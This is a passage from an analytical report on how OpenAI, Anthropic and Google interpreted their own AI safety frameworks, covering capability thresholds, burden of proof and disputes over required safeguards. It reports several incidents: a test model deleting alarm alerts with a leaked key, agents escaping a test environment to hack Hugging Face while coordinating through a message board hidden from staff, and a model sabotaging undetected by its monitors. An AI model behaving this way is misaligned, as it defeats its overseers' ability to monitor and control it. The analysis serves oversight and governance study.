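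The outcome then depends on the burden of proof. Suppose that 20 of 100 models have High capability, and that the tests flag 19 of them along with 20 of the 80 models that lack it. Just under half of the 39 flagged models have the capability. A developer that needed proof of the capability before adding safeguards would leave them off all 39, since each model is slightly more likely to lack the capability than to have it. A developer that had to rule the capability out would add safeguards to all 39. Both developers would probably clear the other 61 models, since only 1 of them has the capability.

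OpenAI chose to add safeguards unless it could rule out the capability. Critics later disputed whether it had applied all the safeguards that a High rating required.

OpenAI's method is less cautious than it looks in one respect, because its definition of High has two alternatives joined by "or", but its tests require all three skills together. A model that was excellent at finding flaws but unreliable over a long operation would fit the second alternative and still fail a canary test. OpenAI defends this by appealing to the threshold's purpose, arguing that past attacks that did severe harm needed all three skills. This purposive reading makes the threshold harder to cross. OpenAI may be right about past attackers, but a criminal using a model with two of the skills might supply the third. The Safety Advisory Group did consider other evidence before it cleared earlier models, so it did not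 rely on failed tests alone.

In one of the Cyber Range scenarios, the wording of the test also conflicted with its purpose. The model had to steal a secret without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, then used a key it found in a log file to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and took the secret. OpenAI described shortcuts like this as "realistic but unintended tradecraft". After OpenAI fixed the leak, the model could not find another way through, and OpenAI recorded the scenario as a fail. That result is fair for a test of stealth, but the deleted alerts are better evidence of whether the model could help rob a real company.

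### Two ways to meet Anthropic's AI research threshold

A hacking test has a clear result, because the model either steals the secret or doesn't. It is much harder to tell whether AI is speeding up AI research, because the evidence is the output of a whole company over many months. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic set the threshold at one model being able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. It added that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible.

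Zinner sets out two ways to cross the threshold under the version in force since July. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second applies if improvement across models speeds up enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years' normal progress in one. Anthropic has to compare the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

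These edits make the threshold harder to meet in one way and easier in another. If progress averaged 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024 but held at 15 for a long period, the February wording would require 20 points a year and the July wording would require 30. However, a forecast is now explicitly enough.

The condition about causes excludes speed-ups that people produced. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers developed that technique, so the gain would not count towards the threshold unless AI had done much of the work. Ignoring gains from hiring or luck makes sense if the threshold is meant to warn of AI improving itself in a loop. It makes less sense if the main aim is to leave time to prepare safeguards,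 because faster progress shortens that time whatever its cause.

Anthropic also warns in the policy that doubling progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the difference. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not worked on its assessment.) A model's capability comes from training compute and better methods. If each contributes half of normal progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must contribute three times as much as before to double the total.

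Better methods depend in turn on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of finding better methods rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times for the start of a doubling, and perhaps ten by now, because the easy ideas run out sooner when people find them faster.

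In April, Anthropic had reached a very different figure for the productivity gain needed to double overall progress. Its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and the company thought the doubling would take roughly ten times that gain, or fortyfold. In an informal poll in October, staff estimated that their best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. That is enough to meet the threshold if Cotra's calculations are right, but less than a third of what is needed by Anthropic's April estimate.

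### The right answer from the wrong evidence

The February policy came with a risk report, in which Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

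The survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and earlier research had shown how badly people judge their own speed-up from AI. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests of the model and three months of public use had turned up no sign that the model could automate a key field.

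Anthropic's determination was therefore probably correct, but a developer that reaches the right answer this way can't rely on the same method for its next model. METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which change before or while progress speeds up. Benchmark scores are lagging indicators, which change only afterwards. A new model's score reflects research from months earlier, and it takes several models to establish a faster trend.

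Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and luck can put a model's score 3 points above or below the trend. If the pace doubles, a model released two months later will be 2.5 points ahead of the old trend, which could easily be luck. After six months the gap is 7.5 points, which is hard to attribute to luck, but by then the company has already made as much progress as it normally makes in a year.

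Leading indicators give earlier warning but are usually worse proxies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company added that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and is a poor guide to its quality.

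People outside a company also see benchmark trends later than its staff do, because its newest models may not be released for months, if at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump.

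### Just under two

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models up to 15 July. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by "less than a factor of 2", and rated the risk from automated research as low. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found "noticeably less conviction" in that rating, because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. Once nearly every new model scores close to the maximum, a test can no longer show that a model is below a capability threshold.

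Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which it let METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

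METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold but did not conclude that it had. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been met by 15 July.

Read literally, the estimate of 1.97 is below the threshold of 2. The Supreme Court held the Locke family to their filing deadline by the same reasoning, but nobody doubted which day the family had filed, whereas the margin of error on 1.97 is many times larger than the gap of 0.03. Anthropic's decision not to designate also shows how far the burden of proof had moved. Under its 2024 rule, a private admission that the company had plausibly passed the mark would have been enough. Under the July 2026 wording, Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling, so the kind of doubt that led to safeguards for Claude Opus 4 was no longer sufficient.

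METR published a wider study in November, after spending eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports most of the study's figures used below. The benchmark scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many tests into one number.

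| Estimate | Basis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Benchmark trend since Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic, April | Benchmark trend since Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| Anthropic, August (public) | Leading indicators | Less than 2 |
| METR, November | Figures in the private August report | 1.97 |
| METR, November | Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
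| METR, November | The same question, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, November | Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The lower figure of 1.4 may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. It may also mean that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

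METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which is relevant to the policy's last condition.

Cotra concluded from this evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That follows if doubling the fastest earlier pace is enough and "about twice" counts as twice. The policy's other comparison, with the pace Anthropic would expect without AI, is harder to satisfy. At a pace of 1.9, the extra progress is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72. Without AI's contribution the pace would have been about 1.18, and 1.9 is only 1.6 times that. Applying the threshold takes as much judgement as applying a standard would, even though the number two makes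 it look like a bright-line rule, because someone has to choose a baseline, a set of models and a method of analysis.

Outsiders can do little to check these choices. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, and publishing the details might even have worked against the threshold's purpose, but the redactions left the public relying on METR's word.

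METR's judgment also depends partly on Anthropic. For an earlier assessment of the model Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

### Met by expectation

While METR was finishing its study, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on 26 October. As Zinner recounts, the company warned investors in the filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November Anthropic added that this had already happened once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment on 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.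 It also removed a sentence telling investors that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The determination is compatible with Anthropic's tentative finding, a day earlier in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold. That finding is about one model, which Anthropic also didn't think was close to replacing its researchers, whereas the determination is about the pace Anthropic expects from a series of models, including some it hasn't finished.

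This applied the word "expect" literally, and it served the threshold's purpose better than waiting would have. Anthropic's planned protections at this threshold include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats. They are most useful if they are running before research speeds up further. With the figures in the earlier example, a company that waited for proof of the doubling from benchmarks would start the work about half a year late.

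The prospectus may have encouraged disclosure. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face expensive lawsuits, so its lawyers have a reason to disclose a threshold that it may have met. At a product launch, the pressure is mostly against disclosure. But investors may also welcome news that AI is doubling a company's pace of research, so the filing isn't a clean test of candour. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and readers interested in safety had to find the determination in a document written for investors.

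Forecasts are also much harder to check than test results. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but redactions kept it from describing them. If Anthropic's forecast is wrong, the company has taken some precautions early. The opposite mistake would be harder to catch, because a developer that doesn't want to meet such a threshold can decline to make a forecast and then truthfully report that it expects nothing. A purposive reader would ask what a competent forecaster with the same data would expect. Developers could make that question answerable by giving dated forecasts to an outside assessor, who would publish them a year later beside the results.

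### OpenAI's slower alarm

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement has a leading and a lagging indicator. A model meets the leading indicator if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist. It meets the lagging indicator if it brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months.

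In May 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Red Line for AI Self-Improvement Is Fundamentally Flawed*, objected that the lagging test would be met too late. If "several months" means three, then under a literal reading OpenAI could make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to halt development. At about four weeks per generation, that is three generations of models. The roughly twofold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic would fall well short of the threshold.

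The leading test might not catch the danger earlier, as OpenAI could argue it is meant to, because a company might reach the fivefold pace with thousands of AI agents working together, none of them a superhuman scientist. A better defence is that the two companies' thresholds trigger different responses. OpenAI promises to halt development, and a company that halts because of a statistical blip loses far more than one that starts logging its research. That justifies waiting for better evidence, but not waiting until the models that the halt was meant to prevent already exist. OpenAI could keep its factor of five and still act on a forecast of reaching it, as Anthropic did with its factor of two.

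OpenAI also has a lower threshold for self-improvement, set at the ability of a capable mid-career research engineer. In February it concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached this threshold. One of the tests asked the model to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and it did slightly worse than its predecessor. Developers can still use tests to conclude that a model is below a threshold if the tests are hard enough for the model to fail.

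### When doubt becomes routine

Such tests are getting scarcer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". As tests saturate, "cannot rule out" becomes true of every new model, so the designation no longer distinguishes between models.

OpenAI would probably have given GPT-5.3-Codex the same biology rating with better or worse test scores. The company treated the model as High "as we did for other models in the GPT-5 series". It still ran the tests, and the results were mixed. The model scored below the median expert's 42% on questions about fixing published laboratory procedures, but above the median expert's 22.1% on virology questions.

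A routine designation does little harm where the safeguards are cheap and already running. In practice, it is a purposive reading that works in one direction, since developers can add the safeguards when in doubt but need strong evidence to remove them. But it takes away their reason to find out whether the danger is real, which someone will need to know when the next higher threshold comes into question. It also lets a company treat its models as dangerous for years without having to acknowledge that one is.

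The more serious worry is that developers apply the precautionary standard only where it requires little of them. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted it for misuse, where it meant adding filters and controls that let the launch go ahead. In August 2026 Anthropic thought it had plausibly passed its AI research threshold, which calls for much more ambitious work, but it did not formally determine that it had. These few cases can't show that the amount of work was the reason, and Anthropic did make the determination three months later. A framework could guard against the problem by fixing the burden of proof for each threshold in advance. It could also require every precautionary designation to include a review date and a description of the result that would confirm or lift it.

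## Disputes over what a threshold requires and which models it covers

A developer that accepts that a model may have crossed a threshold still has to work out what it promised to do next. In February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule the capability out. Five days after the release, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the watchdog group the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of leaving out a safeguard required for High models. The omission could be unlawful under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that it had never meant the safeguard to apply to a model like this one.

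### Three passages about a model that might escape

The safeguard concerned misalignment, here meaning the risk that the model would act against OpenAI's wishes even if no criminal was using it. OpenAI addressed that risk in three places in its framework.

OpenAI's main table of thresholds lists the dangers of each capability in one column and the required safeguards in another. In the safeguards column for High cybersecurity, OpenAI required protection against misuse "for external deployment" and against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use of the model inside the company. It attached no other condition to either requirement.

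In the dangers column of the same row, OpenAI described a model that could get past its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) or the systems that monitor it, leaving the company unable to track any other risk. OpenAI wrote that this danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

OpenAI defined long-range autonomy in a separate table of capabilities it was still studying. A model has this capability if it can carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack. Next to that definition, OpenAI wrote that a model with High or Critical capability in any tracked category would require a "misalignment" safeguards report, which sets out the protections and the evidence that they work.

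In the system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI disclosed that it was already using GPT-5.3-Codex internally. It had been monitoring its internal models for five months, but not in real time, and it conceded that the monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to support a safeguards report on internal deployment. It added that it had "recently realized" that its framework was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every model with High cyber capability needed the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI said its "intended meaning" was that only models that also had long-range autonomy needed them, and that it had no evidence that this model had such autonomy.

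The Midas Project relied on the safeguards column. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The critics read the wording literally, while OpenAI appealed to what it had meant, and OpenAI's reading removed a duty.

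### Which reading is better?

The text favours the critics. OpenAI put a condition on each safeguard, "external" for one and "large-scale internal" for the other, and could easily have added "if the model has long-range autonomy". The Delaware Supreme Court reasoned the same way about the Auris robot when it refused to add an approval route that the parties could have named themselves. OpenAI began the entry with the word "require", which weakens any defence based on the safeguards column's heading, "guidelines". The framework doesn't define "large-scale", so OpenAI might also have argued that its internal use didn't qualify. That would have been awkward, because it described the system that monitored its staff's use of Codex as "large-scale".

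OpenAI has a better argument from the structure of the table. Each safeguard presumably addresses a danger in the same row, and the only danger there that involves misalignment depends on autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it chooses safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways a harm could occur. If a model can't act alone for long, a misalignment safeguard may have nothing to prevent.

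But the framework's appendix on misalignment undermines the reading that the duty applies only to models with long-range autonomy. The appendix lists five ways to meet the required standard, and the first is to show that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. Only the High cybersecurity row in the table of thresholds refers to that appendix. If the duty covered only models with long-range autonomy, the first option would be almost useless in the one row where it applies. Justice Ginsburg made a similar point about redundancy in Yates v. United States, the case about the missing fish. The more natural reading is that the duty covers every High cyber model in wide internal use, and that OpenAI can satisfy it by proving that a model isn't autonomous.

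The two readings place the burden of proof differently. If autonomy is part of the trigger, OpenAI has no duty until somebody finds evidence of autonomy. If a lack of autonomy is a way of satisfying the duty, OpenAI needs evidence of that lack, which the appendix describes as evaluations showing that the model cannot act as the threat model describes. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy and said it "had to lean on" substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, so it could not have met the standard that way.

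An appeal to purpose helps OpenAI only if it was right that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The safeguard exists to stop a skilled hacking model from escaping and disabling its monitoring, and a model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to do either. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that substitute tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The model also failed at all of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, which supports OpenAI's claim.

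The system card also contains evidence to the contrary. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours, and it was still making new findings after 50 million tokens. OpenAI wrote that its attack simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". When Apollo Research, a safety evaluator, told the model to sabotage other AI systems in a simple simulated setting, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo found little sign that the model would deceive people unprompted, but warned that results like these could weaken safety arguments based on what a model is unable to do, a category that includes OpenAI's argument about autonomy.

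The definitions also overlap. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex its High rating partly because it could not rule out that the model could automate a whole attack. A model that could do that would come close to having long-range autonomy, since OpenAI's example of autonomy is an undirected cyberattack. Autonomy requires a little more, including the ability to trick people when an attack calls for it. Still, when OpenAI was unsure about the model's hacking skill, it assumed the model had it, but in the same document it took doubt about autonomy as a reason to assume the model lacked it.

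Under the contract rule that doubtful words are read against their author, any ambiguity would count against OpenAI. If Calvin is right that there was none, OpenAI loses without the rule. But the rule isn't needed here, because the text and the appendix already favour the critics, and a purposive reading favours OpenAI only if something is true that OpenAI had no good way to test.

OpenAI probably did not make up its stated intention to fit this case, because the phrase "in conjunction with" had been in the framework for ten months. The timing is harder to defend, because the disputed duty applied to internal use, which had begun before the company told anyone how it read the rule. OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in future versions of the framework, but it has not yet published one.

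Five months after the dispute, agents running on later OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the agents had worked together for months before the attack, leaving each other notes on a message board that staff didn't know about. These reports don't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous. But the events are hard to reconcile with even OpenAI's narrower reading, under which a High cyber model that can act alone for long periods needs misalignment safeguards inside the company. OpenAI could reply that the agents were taking part in tests and that a test is not a "deployment",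 but that would be a literal reading, and in February the company had relied on its intentions instead.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No action over the release appears to have become public since, so OpenAI's reading has prevailed by default. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of a company beyond following a plan that it wrote and can change.

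### What OpenAI stopped, and why

OpenAI makes the much more demanding promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified a Critical standard. The company came close to having to halt in August 2026, when tests of Astra alarmed its staff. It had already stopped some work for a different reason.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face attack | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then restored them case by case | The attack |
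| Over the following weeks | Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks | The attack, by its September account |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls | The threshold |
| 18 August | Reported that many Astra workloads were still paused and its largest planned training run was on hold, while smaller-scale training continued | Both |
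| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back | New security requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Determined that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release | The threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra | The safeguards were judged sufficient |

The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It attracted the most attention, and people easily mistake it for the halt that the framework promised. In its August announcement, OpenAI mentioned the attack and the Astra results together before describing the pause, and it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI was clearer in September, when it wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident, in which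 Astra had no part, to make its training systems more secure. Since OpenAI was responding to a break-in, the pause is poor evidence that it would have stopped training because a model reached a threshold.

OpenAI's response to the threshold was narrower. On 7 August it announced that it was pausing "internal activities involving Astra that do not yet meet" its stricter controls, while activities that met them could continue. It began monitoring everything Astra did with tools, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work, and it moved safety research into the new secure environments first.

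### Halting, slowing and pacing

OpenAI's wording softened over several weeks. Its framework uses the word "halt". On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the framework as requiring OpenAI to "slow down development". By 18 August, OpenAI was calling its approach "pacing".

On a strict reading, "halt further development" means OpenAI must stop any training that would make the model more capable. OpenAI continued some of Astra's training throughout August under the new controls, which this reading would forbid. In its defense, the company could cite several other passages in the framework that require safeguards "during development" for a Critical model, a requirement that would make no sense if all development had to stop.

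Those passages can be reconciled with the promise to halt. The promise covers the period before a Critical standard exists, and the passages about safeguards explain how to develop a Critical model after that. This reading gives every sentence a use, whereas the promise in the table would add nothing to the general rule if OpenAI could skip the halt whenever it had some safeguards in place.

A literal reader could still excuse OpenAI because of the dates. The promise applies to a model that "can" do certain things, and on 7 August OpenAI knew only that Astra might be able to. For a model that merely "appears likely" to cross a threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to start work on safeguards, which it had done. On this reading, the duty to halt began and ended on 1 September, when OpenAI made its formal determination and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement.

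That result would make the promise ineffective, because a developer that chooses when to make a determination could always wait until its safeguards were ready. There is no sign that OpenAI delayed for this reason. It ran more tests during those weeks and told the public about its doubts the day after it formed them. But the danger from a partly trained model doesn't depend on whether anyone has made a formal determination, so a purposive reader would start the halt at the first serious doubt.

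### Was there a Critical standard?

OpenAI's framework sets out detailed security practices only for High models. OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but had not done so when Astra arrived. OpenAI did not break a promise, since it had only stated an expectation, but nobody outside the company had a standard to compare its measures with.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted copies of the model, tighter access, monitors that alert staff who can stop a task, and alignment tests that a new version must pass before employees can use it. The card also summarizes the internal report on which the Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation to release the model. But OpenAI does not appear to have published anything that it calls a Critical standard. It may have written one privately, which would satisfy the literal promise, because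 the framework requires OpenAI only to "specify" the standard.

A list of measures isn't a standard, because it doesn't specify how well the measures have to work. In one set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, run without OpenAI's other safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but outsiders can't tell whether 91.5% is a pass. When testers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without being caught, and OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Outsiders can't tell how much weight to give these findings either, although monitoring was one of the main protections that let development continue.

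OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. If the safeguards in it are the missing standard, they came eleven weeks after OpenAI released the model that needed them.

OpenAI went further than its promise in one way, by keeping individual projects paused until their safeguards were running, although a written standard would have satisfied the promise. This purposive reading was sensible and may have made Astra safer than literal compliance would have. But these pauses were less than most people would understand by "halt".

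### A generous reading of "many"

OpenAI was much less lenient in deciding whether Astra had reached the threshold, which refers awkwardly to "many hardened" systems and "all severity levels". OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra could take over a computer through a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to defeat the official version. Astra took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

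Irregular tested Astra separately on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and its predecessor solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI read the threshold's description by its purpose, which made the rule stricter, as people who fear automated cyberattacks would want. In its announcement, it paraphrased the threshold as finding and exploiting flaws "across many well-protected systems", leaving out the severity levels. OpenAI did not argue, as a company trying to avoid the threshold could have, that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems, that Irregular's results cast doubt on "hardened", or that nobody had checked "all severity levels".

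### "Not a frontier model" and "experimental"

A developer can also avoid arguing about what a threshold requires by deciding that its commitments don't cover the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its developer service on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI reported that the model solved about 55% of problems on a standard test of fixing software bugs, compared with 33% for GPT-4o.

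OpenAI published the second version of its framework the day after it released GPT-4.1. The framework covers "every frontier model" that the company plans to deploy externally but doesn't define "frontier", so the Safety Advisory Group has to decide doubtful cases. OpenAI later argued that GPT-4.1 did not surpass its reasoning model o3, which the company released with a system card that same week.

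That is a reasonable argument about danger, since a weaker model is unlikely to add a catastrophic risk if the company has already tested a stronger one. But a system card is also meant to let outsiders check the company's judgement. If the company publishes no card because it considers the model too ordinary to need one, outsiders can't see the evidence for that judgement. The company could have answered its critics with little effort by publishing a page with the test results and the reason for the exemption.

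Google gave a weaker reason for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. It released the model in March 2025, calling it its most intelligent, and within a week anyone with a free account could use it. The card did not appear until mid-April. Google said the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the card when it made the model generally available. In 2023 it had joined other companies in promising the White House that they would publish safety reports on all significant new public releases of models more powerful than the current frontier.

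A trial open to the whole public exposes people to the same risks as an ordinary launch, even though Google had tested the model before releasing it and companies do learn from limited trials. The promise is meant to inform people about those risks, and its wording has no exception for experiments. The gap is harder to dismiss because Google DeepMind later found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its warning level for assisting cyberattacks. In August 2025, sixty British politicians accused Google in an open letter of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit, which Google denied.

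Both companies used a word to take a model out of scope. Outsiders can check whether a model is "frontier" by comparing it with other models, but a company decides for itself whether to call a model "experimental". If that label is enough to postpone a safety report, a developer could keep a popular product experimental for a year, as technology companies have often done with "beta" software. Under a purposive reading, whether a report is due would depend on how many people can use the model and what it can do.

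### Admitting the breach

When Anthropic disclosed lapses under its first policy in October 2024, it used the wording of its rules to decide whether it had broken them and their purpose to decide how much each breach mattered. It could have denied the breaches by arguing that the testing deadline, which it missed by three days, was "intended" to prevent long delays, or that the placeholder tests it replaced were obviously temporary. Those arguments would have been at least as plausible as OpenAI's claim about long-range autonomy. Anthropic's approach preserves a rule's meaning for the next case, and outsiders can accept that the company broke the rule while disagreeing about the harm.

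The approach is easier when the stakes are low. In 2024 no law allowed a company to be fined for breaching its framework, but SB 53, which made such fines possible, had been in effect for five weeks when OpenAI wrote. A company that admits a literal breach now gives the attorney general most of what is needed for a case against it. This may be an unintended drawback of enforcement, and a regulator could reduce it by treating prompt admissions of harmless breaches leniently.

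### Who read the promise, and when

The table combines these cases with the determinations and amendments from earlier sections. "Tighter" means that following the purpose would add to the developer's duties, and "looser" means that it would reduce them.

| Case | Who read the promise | Which way purpose cut | When the developer announced its reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lapses, 2024 | Anthropic | Neither way; Anthropic used it only to judge the harm | After the lapses |
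| Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, 2025 | Google | Tighter, but Google relied on the label "experimental" | After release |
| GPT-4.1's system card, 2025 | OpenAI | Looser on safeguards, tighter on disclosure | After release |
| Insider exclusion in Anthropic's security standard, 2025 | Anthropic, by amendment | Looser | Eight days before release |
| Claude Opus 4's rating, 2025 | Anthropic | Tighter | At release |
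| GPT-5.3-Codex's rating, 2026 | OpenAI | Tighter | At release |
| GPT-5.3-Codex's misalignment safeguards, 2026 | OpenAI | Looser, if the model lacked autonomy | At public release, after internal use had begun |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold, August 2026 | Anthropic | Tighter, but Anthropic relied on an estimate just under two | After it was using the models |
| Astra's rating, 2026 | OpenAI | Tighter | Before release |
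| Astra's "halt", 2026 | OpenAI | Tighter on running safeguards, looser on what had to stop | As the threshold pause began |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold, November 2026 | Anthropic | Tighter, and the word "expect" agreed | Before finishing some of the models it had forecast |

In every case the developer was the first to interpret its own commitment, and no outsider had the power to overrule it. Developers took the stricter view in four of the five cases about whether a model was dangerous enough to cross a threshold. But in all five cases about which models a commitment covered or what it required, they chose a reading that required less of them than a strict reading would have.

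These are only the cases that became public, and companies advertise their caution while watchdogs look for a lack of it, so the totals can't be used to estimate how often developers excuse themselves. Publicity doesn't obviously explain the split between the two kinds of question. A more likely explanation is that strict readings of scope or consequences are more burdensome for the company. By the time it announces that a model is over a threshold, it has usually prepared the safeguards, and the announcement also advertises how capable the model is. But a strict reading of scope or consequences can require it to write a new report, build a new monitoring system or stop a training run.

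Among the readings that loosened a duty, the amendment to Anthropic's security standard was the only one that a developer published before acting. Eight days' notice gave outsiders little time to respond, but after the amendment Anthropic could no longer claim that the old wording had always had the new meaning. A reading that a company announces late can still bind it later. OpenAI's February note came too late to affect GPT-5.3-Codex, but in it OpenAI stated that a High cyber model with long-range autonomy needs misalignment safeguards before wide internal use. Critics can now quote that statement for every model that OpenAI describes as able to work alone.
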